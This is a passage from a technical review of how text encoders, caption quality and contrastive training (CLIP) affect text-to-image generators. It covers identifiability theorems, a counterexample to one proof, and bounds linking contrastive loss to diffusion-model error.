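| Halcyon | Learned from captions | 0.52 billion in one network | 48.0 |
| LlamaGen | FLAN-T5-XL | 1.22 + 0.90 billion | 63.3 |
| Halcyon | Learned from captions | 1.6 billion in one network | 35.3 |
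| JiT-T2I | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.70 + 1.10 billion | 41.0 |

Halcyon needed far less computation, 275 times less than JiT-T2I. But that figure includes the computation used to train Qwen3, which developers can download for free. The systems also differ in more than their source of text vectors. JiT-T2I, for example, is a flow-matching model that works directly on pixels.

The more useful experiments varied Halcyon's own training. In one, the team spent the first part of a fixed budget on text without images and the rest on image-caption pairs. Text-only training did not improve the images. Because the budget was fixed, this shows only that text is a poor substitute for pairs, not that it is useless. To test whether text helps when it doesn't replace pairs, the team added image tokens to a small Qwen3 model that had already finished its language training, then trained it on the same pairs. Halcyon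 achieved a lower distance than this model as well.

The result agrees with two earlier ones that Chandrasegaran and colleagues cite. Pretraining the text encoder of Parti, a Google generator from 2022, reduced the training loss only slightly, and a 2024 study found little benefit in starting such generators from a language model. The result is harder to reconcile with the encoder comparisons in which changing the encoder greatly altered how well images followed prompts. Part of the reason may be the choice of measure, since a Fréchet distance, like FID, doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. Another difference is that the encoders in those comparisons were frozen, and a generator can't recover information that a frozen encoder has dropped or buried.

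### Better captions

If a generator learns the link between words and images from its own training pairs, better captions should improve it even when its text encoder stays the same. OpenAI tested this for DALL-E 3, its 2023 generator. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that generators ignore parts of a prompt because the captions they learn from are noisy and inaccurate. Web text that accompanies a picture often doesn't describe it. A photograph of a dog on a red sofa may have the caption "Sunday mood", so the pair doesn't help the generator link the words "dog", "sofa" or "red" to what they look like.

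OpenAI trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions and used it to relabel the training images. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI first trained three test models, one each on human captions, short synthetic captions and detailed synthetic captions. Betker and colleagues report that training on detailed captions substantially improved how well images followed prompts. OpenAI trained the final system on 95% synthetic captions.

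In the formula at the start of this section, a detailed caption increases the difference between the predictions with and without text, so using the words lowers the generator's denoising loss more. Zeng and colleagues found that training with five synthetic captions per image worked better than training with one, and that the advantage was greater when there were fewer images. Several captions of the same picture mention different things in it and describe the same things in different words.

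Caption rewriting is thus a rival explanation for much of the progress since 2022. Over the same period, developers were replacing CLIP with language models, and the two changes are hard to separate because detailed captions don't help much if the encoder cuts them off after 77 tokens. Synthetic captions also bring in outside knowledge, since the captioning model has learned from other data and its image encoder may have been trained contrastively.

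### How often a concept appears

Even with accurate captions, a generator can learn only about things that occur in them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in the training data. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted the training pairs in which each concept appeared in both the caption and the image, using an image-tagging model to check the images. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

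For both kinds of model, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of pairs})$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the test. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs adds five points, adding another five requires 100,000 pairs in total. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, so a generator is at the low end of this line for most concepts. When the team asked three generators, including SDXL, to draw some of the rarest concepts, they often failed. For example, they couldn't depict an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

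The evidence is less direct for generators than for CLIP. The main generator plots use an aesthetic score, which measures how attractive an image looks, although the team reports similar trends for CLIP scores and human ratings. To rule out other causes, the team removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test data, and separately used a dataset of synthetic images and captions. The trend held in both checks, but both used CLIP models. The team also averaged performance over groups of concepts with similar counts, which makes the trend look neater and hides differences between individual concepts.

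The study also found that the caption and image shared no listed concept in 14% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, the dataset used for the generators. A generator can learn little from such captions, which supports the reasoning behind DALL-E 3's new captions.

### What is left for a pretrained encoder

A pretrained encoder should help most with rare words. A generator trained on only three captioned images of ocarinas can't learn much about them from those images, but an encoder that places "ocarina" near "flute" and "whistle" would let it use what it has learned about similar objects.

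CLIP is poorly placed to provide this help, because its performance also drops as concepts become rarer, in the same way. When a generator with a CLIP text encoder fails on a rare concept, the failure could therefore come from the encoder or from the rest of the generator. Collecting different pairs for CLIP helps little, since web datasets tend to lack the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 in concept frequencies across four datasets. A language model is more likely to have learned the word for a rare concept, because it can train on text that has no picture.

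A pretrained encoder also shortens training. In the toy experiment, the generator with T5 reached its final accuracy sooner than the one with random vectors, although it was no more accurate in the end on captions of the familiar form.

Halcyon would be suitable for measuring how much language pretraining helps with rare words. One could train two versions on the same pairs, one with a pretrained language model and one without, then score separately for common and rare words how well their images match the prompts. If the third view is right, the two versions should score about equally on common words, and any advantage of language pretraining should grow as words become rarer.

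## What identifiability theorems prove about contrastive training

Comparisons of text encoders measure how well a generator works with CLIP, but not what CLIP has learned. Other researchers study that question mathematically. They assume that hidden variables, called latent factors, produced each image and its caption, and try to prove which of these factors contrastive training is guaranteed to recover. Such a guarantee is called an identifiability result. Daunhawer and colleagues, who credited CLIP with contributing to text-to-image generation, published one for pairs of different kinds of data, such as images and captions.

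### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose every picture in a collection shows the same teapot, and only its horizontal and vertical position vary. Each coordinate is a number between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally common, so the positions fill a square evenly. An unknown process turns the two numbers into pixels. Researchers call this process the mixing function because each pixel can depend on both numbers. The task is to recover the two numbers from the pictures.

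Now imagine a swirl that turns each point of the square around the centre. The angle depends on the point's distance from the centre and fades smoothly to zero before the edge. With $r$ for the distance, $\varphi$ for the direction and $\alpha(r)$ for the angle, the swirl is

$$S(r,\varphi) = (r,\ \varphi + \alpha(r))$$

The swirl only rotates each circle around the centre, so it preserves areas and the swirled points still fill the square evenly. If the angle is 180 degrees at a distance of 0.2 and 90 degrees at a distance of 0.3, a teapot at (0.7, 0.5) has the swirled coordinates (0.3, 0.5), and a teapot at (0.8, 0.5) has (0.5, 0.8).

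The swirled coordinates explain the pictures exactly as well as the true ones. They too are independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a mixing function that first undoes the swirl turns them into the same pictures. Collecting more pictures doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same pictures equally often. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the problem is general. If the mixing function is nonlinear, one can't recover even independent factors from single observations without further assumptions. (For linear mixing, a method called independent component analysis, or ICA, usually works.)

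### How pairs help

Suppose instead that the pictures come in pairs, with the teapot in nearly the same place in both. The positions (0.7, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5) are 0.1 apart, but their swirled versions are 0.36 apart. An encoder that has to give paired pictures similar embeddings therefore does better with the true coordinates than with the swirled ones.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the latent factors form a vector $z$ of length one and that all directions are equally common. The vector $\tilde z$ behind the second picture of a pair is usually close to $z$, with density

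$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}$$

This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ means closer pairs. Let $h(z)$ be the embedding of the picture made from $z$, and $\tau$ the temperature. As the number of wrong matches in a batch grows without limit, the contrastive loss, minus a term that depends only on that number, approaches the cross-entropy between the true density (up to a constant) and the one the encoder implies:

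$$q_h(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$$

The cross-entropy is lowest when the two densities are equal, which requires $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z$ for every pair of vectors. The encoder then preserves all angles, so it can only rotate or reflect the sphere. Contrastive training thus recovers the arrangement of the latent vectors but not their original axes.

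That strong conclusion follows from strong assumptions about the distributions. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assumed much less. They considered pairs of a picture and an altered copy, and divided the latent factors into content, which is identical in both, and style, which may change. Their theorems are about recovering the content factors as a group, separate from style, even when the factors depend on one another.

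Their experiments with rendered objects show how much the result depends on what differs within a pair. When the pairs were small crops of the same picture, the background colour could be predicted perfectly from the embedding, but the object's class only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes. When the team also distorted the colours at random, accuracy for the class rose to 100%. The crops must have shown enough of the object to identify its class in both cases. With the colours intact, the background was probably enough to match most pairs, so learning the object's shape would have lowered the loss very little. Captions have a similar effect on CLIP, since they determine which features of an image help match it to its caption.

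### Images and captions as different kinds of data

The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that one mixing function produced both members of a pair. That is reasonable for two crops of a photograph but not for a photograph and a sentence. Daunhawer and colleagues therefore use two mixing functions and four groups of latent factors:

- Content, $c$, is exactly the same for the image and the caption. An example is a teapot's position, if the caption always gives it correctly.
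- Style, $s$, affects both but can differ between them. An object may be turquoise in the image and "green" in the caption.
- Image-specific factors, $m_1$, such as the lighting, affect only the image.
- Text-specific factors, $m_2$, such as the choice of phrasing, affect only the caption.

With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the mixing functions, $x$ for the image, $y$ for the caption and $\tilde s$ for the caption's version of the style,

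$$x = r_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad y = r_2(c, \tilde s, m_2)$$

The mixing functions must be smooth and have smooth inverses, so each image or caption determines all the factors that generated it. The factors must be continuous, and all combinations of their values must be possible. Content may influence style, but the image-specific and text-specific factors must be independent of everything else. Each style factor must have some chance of changing between the image and the caption, since a factor that never changed would count as content.

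Daunhawer and colleagues do not analyse CLIP's loss directly. They use a simplified version that is meant to capture its behaviour with an unlimited number of wrong matches. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - g(y)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(f(x)) + H(g(y))\big]$$

The first term, called alignment, is the average distance between matching embeddings. $H$ is the differential entropy, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread over a cube with one dimension per content factor and coordinates between 0 and 1. If the embeddings fill the cube evenly, their entropy is 0, the highest possible value. If they evenly fill only half of it, the entropy is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The loss therefore can't be lower than 0.

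### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that any smooth encoders that reach the lowest possible loss block-identify the content. This means that there are invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ such that

$$f(x) = h_1(c), \qquad g(y) = h_2(c)$$

The embeddings would then contain all the information about the content and nothing else. This is called "block" identifiability because the guarantee covers the content as a whole, so no single coordinate has to represent the object's shape or its position.

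The proof first shows that a loss of 0 is achievable. An ideal encoder could undo the mixing function, keep only the content and then even out its distribution with the Darmois construction. This replaces each content factor with its percentile among cases that have the same values for the earlier factors:

$$d_i(c) = P(C_i \le c_i \mid C_1 = c_1, \dots, C_{i-1} = c_{i-1})$$

If a teapot is higher up than in 30% of the pictures with the same horizontal position, its second coordinate is 0.3. Percentiles are spread evenly, so the entropy is 0. The image and the caption have the same content, so the distance between their embeddings is also 0. Any other encoders with the lowest loss must match both values, so their embeddings must agree for almost every pair and fill the cube evenly.

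The next step shows that the embeddings depend only on content. Suppose the image embedding changed with the lighting. Changing only the lighting would then move the image embedding but leave the caption and its embedding the same, so the two embeddings could not agree both before and after the change. Since the factors are continuous, the disagreement would affect a range of cases, and the average distance between the embeddings would be above 0. The same argument excludes phrasing from the text embedding. It also excludes style, because style sometimes changes in only one of the image and the caption.

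The embeddings therefore depend only on content, and they evenly fill a cube with as many dimensions as there are content factors. Daunhawer and colleagues then use an earlier result by Zimmermann and colleagues to conclude that different contents always get different embeddings, but this last step has a gap.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Even without the gap, the theorem would allow very inconvenient embeddings. Suppose the content is the teapot's position in the square, and both encoders recover it perfectly, then apply the swirl to their output. Matching embeddings are still equal, and the embeddings still fill the square evenly because the swirl preserves areas. The loss is therefore still 0, but teapots that are 0.1 apart in the picture can now be 0.36 apart in the embedding. The swirl's angle can also change by any number of full turns between the centre and the edge, so there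 is no limit to how tangled the embedding can be.

Using the ordinary contrastive loss would not change this. When the two embeddings in each matching pair are equal, the expected loss depends only on the distribution of embeddings, which the swirl leaves unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues can exclude swirls because the factors in their pairs differ slightly, so sending neighbouring values far apart raises the loss. If the content is identical in both members of a pair, the loss provides no information about which contents resemble each other.

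A generator that received swirled embeddings would have to learn to undo the swirl. This is possible in principle because no information is missing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be easy. In practice, trained encoders seem to produce embeddings that are much easier to use. In the most complex simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a linear formula predicted the content from the embedding with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) Something other than the theorem must explain this, perhaps a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

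The gap in the proof is more serious, because it allows encoders to lose content. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give a counterexample. For a point $(u_1, u_2)$ in the square, let

$$w(u_1,u_2) = \left(\sqrt{u_1}\cos 4\pi u_2,\ \sqrt{u_1}\sin 4\pi u_2\right)$$

This function bends the square into a disc and wraps it around twice, so points such as (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7) land in the same place. A second function reshapes the disc into a square and keeps the points evenly spread. If both encoders apply these two functions in turn to the content, the loss is 0, yet almost every embedding stands for two different contents. Filling the space evenly therefore doesn't guarantee that different contents get different embeddings.

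Cai and colleagues relied on the same step in an earlier version of their paper. They now prove a weaker, local guarantee. Near almost every value of the content, small changes in content produce distinct embeddings, but two contents that are far apart may share an embedding. Full recovery requires additional assumptions. The gap does not affect the part of the proof that excludes style and the image-specific and text-specific factors, or the main theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, which uses a different argument.

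### The simulations

Daunhawer and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data with five factors in each group, using random neural networks as the two mixing functions. They trained encoders with the contrastive loss, then used a flexible regression model to predict the original factors from the embeddings. The table gives the R² values.

| Dependence between factors | Chance that a style factor changes | Content | Style | Image- or text-specific |
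|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None | 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within groups | 75% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Content influences style | 75% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 75% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The results for content and for the image-specific and text-specific factors fit the theorem well. The high values for style don't necessarily contradict it. If content influences style, one can partly predict style from an embedding that contains only content, just as one can guess that an object is yellow from knowing that it is a banana.

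To find out whether this was the reason, the team trained encoders for ten times as long and then shuffled the content in the test data so that it no longer matched the style. When content influenced style and there was no other dependence, the R² for style was only 0.03, so those encoders had learned just content. It was still 0.50 with dependence within groups, however, and 0.39 with both kinds. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that correlated content factors take up less of the embedding, which leaves room for style. But the theorem allows correlated factors, and at the lowest possible loss the encoders would contain no style, so practical training did not reach the theorem's result even in this simple setting.

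### Multimodal3DIdent

The team also built a dataset of rendered images and captions, Multimodal3DIdent, and trained on 125,000 pairs. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, in one of nine positions. The caption always names the object and its position correctly, so these are content. Colour is style, because the caption uses the nearest colour name from a list picked at random from three. The object's rotation, the spotlight and the background colour affect only the image, and the caption's phrasing, which is one of five, affects only the text.

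The encoders captured the object and its position well when the embedding had at least three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, they also encoded the colour. They mostly discarded the image-specific factors at every size. But a classifier identified a caption's phrasing from its text embedding with 48% to 80% accuracy, depending on the embedding's size, compared with 20% for guessing. According to the theorem, the embedding should have contained no information about phrasing.

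Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. The content is discrete too, which may matter more. Seven objects and nine positions make 63 combinations, so an embedding that depended only on content could take at most 63 values and couldn't fill a continuous space evenly. Encoding the phrasing as well gives the text encoder more values to spread out. In further simulations, encoders still recovered only the content when the content was continuous and the other factors were discrete. When the content was discrete, they also encoded style, especially if the content had few possible values.

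### How well web captions fit the assumptions

Captions consist of words, which are discrete, so web data violate the assumption of continuous factors. A caption also rarely determines everything the theorem requires. "On the left" fits many positions, so if the exact position is supposed to be content, the caption's mixing function has no inverse. Multimodal3DIdent avoids this problem by allowing only positions that a few words can specify. Photographs can also violate the invertibility assumption, for example when a sofa hides half of a dog.

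Nobody knows how many content factors web images and captions share, or whether a fixed number exists. The theorem requires the embedding size to match this number. An embedding that is too small loses content, and one that is too large can also encode other information. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate the number by finding the point at which a larger embedding stopped making much difference to the loss. This worked in the simulation. For Multimodal3DIdent, where the true number was three, it suggested two to four. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions or more, and its developers did not choose that size by counting shared factors.

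CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pairs, but its loss would differ from the simplified one even with unlimited batches. Cai and colleagues derived the limit of the ordinary contrastive loss as batches grow, using the squared-distance version that the theory usually assumes. This limit contains squared distances where the simplified loss has plain ones, and averages over the distances between images and captions where the simplified loss has the entropy of each encoder's embeddings. The two losses may have different optima, so a proof about one may not hold for the other. CLIP also uses cosine similarity and places its embeddings on a sphere instead of a cube.

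CLIP hasn't reached the optimum in the theorem, where an image and its caption would have identical embeddings. The modality gap shows that CLIP's are far from identical. The experiment with small crops also shows that training can learn one easy shared factor and miss another that is equally available.

The assumption that content is exactly the same in every pair may be the least realistic. If even a small share of captions gets an object's colour wrong, colour counts as style, and encoders at the theoretical optimum would ignore it. The theorem would leave CLIP with almost nothing to learn if it were applied strictly to web captions. In practice, a colour word that is right 99% of the time is very useful for picking one caption out of 32,768, and training doesn't need to bring the distance between embeddings down to exactly 0. Daunhawer and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments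 that contrastive learning, given enough capacity, can encode any shared factor, even if it differs in some pairs. This describes CLIP better than the theorem does, but it has not been proved.

### Captions that omit or misstate things

Cai and colleagues included incomplete and inaccurate captions in the theory. In their model, an image shows a set of meaningful factors, such as an object's shape, size and colour. Captions can omit some of these factors, which they call selection bias, and sometimes get others wrong, which they call perturbation bias. If an image of a large black cat is captioned "a red cat", the caption omits the size, misstates the colour and preserves only the kind of animal.

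Their theorem again concerns encoders that reach the lowest value of the simplified loss. The embeddings of both the image and the caption depend only on the factors that captions include and never misstate, and they recover these factors in the local sense described above. The paper allows the factors to depend on one another in any way, whereas Daunhawer and colleagues assume that influence runs only from content to style.

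The image embedding loses factors that the captions consistently omit, even though they are visible in the image, because they never help match the image to its caption. Adding more pairs with the same omissions doesn't change this. The result supports the reasoning behind detailed synthetic captions like those for DALL-E 3, although OpenAI used those captions to train the generator, not a contrastive encoder.

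The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In a simulation with ten independent factors, embeddings almost perfectly predicted the factors that the text included, but hardly predicted the omitted ones at all. The pattern was similar on photographs of real objects with discrete properties. When the distribution of some factors changed between training and testing, encoders trained on text that left out suitable factors even classified the new data better.

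The evidence on real CLIP-style models is less conclusive. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 146 visual concepts in 15 groups. The average colour term appeared in 2.16% of captions, and the average term for image post-processing in 0.0118%. Two OpenCLIP models trained on these captions recognised frequently mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, better than rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. But emotions may also be harder to see in a photograph or less common in the images, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate these causes.

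The theorem also assumes that all captions omit the same factors, whereas only some web captions mention colour, for example. In the theorem, any factor that captions sometimes misstate disappears from the embedding, however rare the errors are. The theory is therefore a good guide to which information is at risk, but not to how much a real encoder retains.

### A model in which nothing has to match exactly

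*Beyond DAGs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of identical content. It points out that sometimes a person describes an existing photograph, and sometimes someone makes an image from an existing text. A model in which influence always runs in one direction can't represent both. The paper's "latent partial causal model" therefore has one set of factors for the image, $z_x$, and another for the text, $z_t$, and links them without specifying a direction. The image and the text also each have other factors that aren't linked.

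To prove anything, Liu and colleagues have to return to the assumptions of Zimmermann and colleagues. The vectors $z_x$ lie on a sphere with all directions equally common, and $z_t$ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution around $z_x$. Contrastive training then recovers the image factors up to a rotation or reflection and a constant shift:

$$f(x) = A z_x + b$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of the rotation or reflection, and $b$ is a constant vector. The result excludes swirls, so a generator could recover the factors with a simple linear formula. However, it assumes that the distribution has the same width in every direction, which means captions must be equally imprecise about everything. Web captions are usually much more reliable about the main object than about the lighting. In simulations, a linear formula recovered the factors with an R² of 0.995 when the assumptions held, and still reached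 about 0.89 in the worst of the tests that violated them.

Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP itself. If its embeddings are a rotated version of independent factors, ICA should find the original axes. They applied FastICA, a standard ICA program, to CLIP's embeddings of celebrity portraits and trained a decoder to reconstruct the faces. Changing one ICA coordinate at a time appeared to change one feature of the face, and they report finding 16 such features.

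They then trained simple classifiers on two labelled pictures per ImageNet category. With the most accurate of four CLIP models, FastICA raised accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Reducing the data to its main directions of variation before applying FastICA raised it to 46.6%. On four altered versions of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 34.4% with FastICA alone and to 37.1% with the reduction first.

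These results suggest that CLIP's embeddings have meaningful axes, but they are weak support for the theorem. FastICA also rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, which could by itself help a classifier with so few examples. The test also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere. If they were, their distribution would look the same after any rotation, and ICA could not find the original axes. Its success, if genuine, is therefore evidence that CLIP's embeddings are not spread this way.

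### What remains for the generator

Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem and experiments concern only what the encoders recover. They make no claims about image generation, so using the theorem to explain the success of image generators requires further steps.

One such step is to explain where the rest of the image comes from. If the theorem held exactly for CLIP, the embedding of a photograph would contain nothing about the lighting, the camera angle or any other image-specific factor. A generator that received only this embedding would have to choose a plausible style for the content, choose the image-specific factors, and apply the mixing function $r_1$ to produce pixels. Contrastive training only teaches the encoder to undo part of $r_1$, so the generator has to learn to apply $r_1$ from its own training images, along with which styles and image-specific factors are common.

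Discarding such details doesn't necessarily harm text-to-image generation. A prompt for a teapot in the top left corner doesn't specify the lighting, so the generator would have to fill it in even with a perfect encoder. The problem arises when a prompt includes a detail that the training captions usually left out, because the embedding may not capture it.

The theorems also apply only to the embeddings that the contrastive loss compares, not to the vectors of individual tokens. They are therefore more relevant to unCLIP, which uses those embeddings, than to Stable Diffusion, which relies mainly on the token vectors.

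Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a generative model trained on pairs can also recover the content as a block, provided it has separate content and style factors and reproduces the distribution of the pairs exactly. An ordinary diffusion model doesn't have this structure, so the theorem doesn't show that one would learn the same factors. But it does show that the guarantee comes largely from the pairs and the assumptions about them, and that a contrastive loss is only one way to use the pairs.

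## Whether a contrastively trained summary is enough to generate from

The identifiability theorems are about the hidden factors that an embedding recovers. But a generator has to produce images with the right probabilities for a given caption, whatever hidden factors lie behind them. Other theoretical work starts from these probabilities and connects CLIP's loss to image generation much more directly.

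### From similarity scores to a distribution over images

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that image $x$ and caption $y$ occur as a pair, and let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be the probabilities of each on its own. Let $S(x,y)$ be CLIP's score for the pair, the cosine similarity divided by the temperature.

Consider the half of CLIP's training in which it picks the image for a caption. One image in the batch comes from $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images that go with the caption. The others come from $p(x)$, since they have nothing to do with it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image $i$ is the right one is

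$$\frac{p(x_i \mid y)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid y)/p(x_j)}$$

CLIP's own estimate has the same form, with $e^{S(x_i,y)}$ in place of each ratio. The loss is lowest when the estimate is correct, so $e^{S(x,y)}$ has to be proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$, which equals $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$. The ideal score is therefore

$$S^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Training only to pick an image for a caption would let the constant differ between captions, and training only on the reverse task would let it differ between images. CLIP trains on both tasks, so the constant must be the same for all pairs. Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, credit this result to earlier work and note that it holds for any batch of at least two pairs. Huh and colleagues used the same formula for learners that get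 only images or only text.

Rearranging the formula gives the distribution a text-to-image generator needs. With $f$ and $g$ for the image and text encoders and $\tau$ for the temperature,

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\,e^{S^*(x,y)} = p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The caption appears only through its embedding $g(y)$. If two captions have the same embedding, they correspond to the same distribution of images, so a generator can use $g(y)$ in place of the words without losing any information about the image.

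For example, suppose there are only dog and cat images, captioned "dog" or "cat", and each matching pair has a probability of 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1. Each kind of image and each caption then has an overall probability of 0.5, so every pair would have a probability of 0.25 if images and captions were independent. The ratios are 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for matches and 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 for mismatches. For the caption "dog", the formula gives dog images a probability of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and cat images 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which are the correct values.

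Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, describe this as tilting. One starts from a world in which images and captions are unrelated, and the score tilts the probabilities towards pairs that belong together. But the score contains only the tilt. The other factor, $p(x)$, is knowledge of what images look like, and contrastive training doesn't supply it. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image makes the division of labour clearer:

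$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x S^*(x,y)$$

CLIP guidance of a generator without text input approximates this formula, so the early CLIP art programs had a sound basis.

### Approximate sufficiency

Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it keeps everything the data say about the quantity of interest. At the ideal score, CLIP's text embedding is a sufficient summary of the caption for predicting the image. Real training doesn't reach the ideal, so Oko and colleagues define a measure of how far a summary falls short:

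$$\text{Suff}(g) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\big\|\,p(x \mid g(y))\big)\Big] = I(x;y) - I(x;g(y))$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. $I$ is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. The measure is the information about the image that is lost when $g(y)$ replaces the caption, so lower is better. In the example, the captions carry 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193 nats of information about the images. An encoder that gave "dog" and "cat" the same vector would lose all of it.

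Oko and colleagues then prove that a low contrastive loss guarantees a low value of this measure. With $N$ pairs in a batch, and with the losses for the two directions added together instead of averaged,

$$\text{Suff}(g) \le \big[\mathcal{L}(S) - \mathcal{L}(S^*)\big]\left(1 + \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the excess loss, the amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the excess loss is zero, the summary is perfectly sufficient at any batch size.

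When the excess loss is not zero, the constant $C$ matters, and it may be enormous for CLIP. It grows as some power of the largest possible value of $e^{S}$. CLIP's cosines mostly lie between 0 and 0.4, so at a temperature of 0.01 the scores span a range of 40. Even if one shifts them to run from −20 to 20, the largest exponential is about 485 million, compared with a batch size of 32,768. One also can't determine the excess loss from a training run, because the lowest possible loss depends on how much information web captions carry about their images, which nobody knows.

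### From contrastive loss to a diffusion model's error

The next step is to bound the error of a diffusion model that receives $g(y)$ instead of the caption. Let $m(x_t,y)$ be the best possible prediction of the clean image from the noisy image $x_t$ and the caption, and let $\hat m(x_t,g(y))$ be the best possible prediction from the noisy image and the embedding. If an image consists of $d$ numbers, none larger than $B$ in absolute value, then

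$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert m(x_t,y) - \hat m(x_t,g(y))\rVert^2\right] \le 2B^2\,\text{Suff}(g)$$

The proof relies on two facts. Distributions with a small divergence can't have very different averages, and conditioning both predictions on the same noisy image can't increase their average disagreement. Together with the previous bound, these facts show that if the excess contrastive loss is small, the diffusion model's error is small too.

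The bound is nearly tight in the example of the dogs and cats. Let each image be a single number, 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and suppose the noisy image is pure noise. The best prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the caption "dog" and −0.6 for "cat". If the encoder doesn't distinguish the captions, the best prediction is always 0, and its mean squared difference from the predictions that use the caption is 0.36. The bound is 2 × 0.193, or about 0.385.

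Oko and colleagues also bound the error in finished images, but their bound grows with the number of pixels and the length of the sampling process. When the denoiser is perfect, the generator draws from $p(x \mid g(y))$, apart from a little leftover noise. The average divergence of that distribution from the correct one is $\text{Suff}(g)$ by definition, which gives a better bound.

All of this assumes that the generator makes the best possible use of the embedding, which would take unlimited training data and a network of unlimited size. It therefore assumes that the most difficult part of image generation, learning what images look like and how they depend on $g(y)$, is already solved. Oko and colleagues have to assume a particular structure for images and text before they can say anything about how much data a real network needs.

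### Images and captions that share one cause

Their model consists of two trees with a common root. The root is a variable with $R$ possible values that stands for the overall subject. In one tree, the root randomly determines a few large parts of the image, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the pixels. The other tree produces the words of the caption in the same way. Given the root $r$, the image and the caption are independent, so

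$$\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \sum_{r} \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(r \mid y)}{p(r)}$$

An ideal text encoder therefore only has to output $R$ numbers, the probability of each root value given the caption. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm, computes these probabilities by passing messages from the words up to the root, one level at a time. Oko and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate it with about one layer per level. This matters because the data needed to learn a general function of so many inputs could grow exponentially with their number. They caution that the proof doesn't show that trained CLIP encoders work this way.

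If the trees have $L$ levels and each node has up to $m$ children, the excess contrastive loss after training on $n$ samples is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2 L^{11} m^2}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. In the paper's simulations, $R$ is 10, $L$ is 4 and $m$ is 3, so the numerator is about 3.8 billion. The simulated models trained for 30,000 steps on fresh batches of 128, or 3.84 million examples, about a thousandth of that. The bound is thus very loose, as the team acknowledges, but it does show that the amount of data needn't explode.

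For the diffusion model, the error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(R L^8 m^2 + M)\,R^5 L^3}{n}} \;+\; R^7 L_B^2\left(\text{Suff}(S) + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the width of a small adapter network between CLIP and the denoiser, $L_B$ reflects how hard it is to tell the root values apart using images, and $\text{Suff}(S)$ measures the insufficiency of CLIP's score in both directions together. The square root is the error from learning to denoise from $n$ captioned images. The rest is the error from using a frozen and imperfect text encoder, and Oko and colleagues show that it vanishes if one trains the text encoder together with the denoiser, as was done for GLIDE. The theorem that comes closest to justifying CLIP as a text encoder therefore includes an error for a frozen CLIP that a jointly trained encoder avoids.

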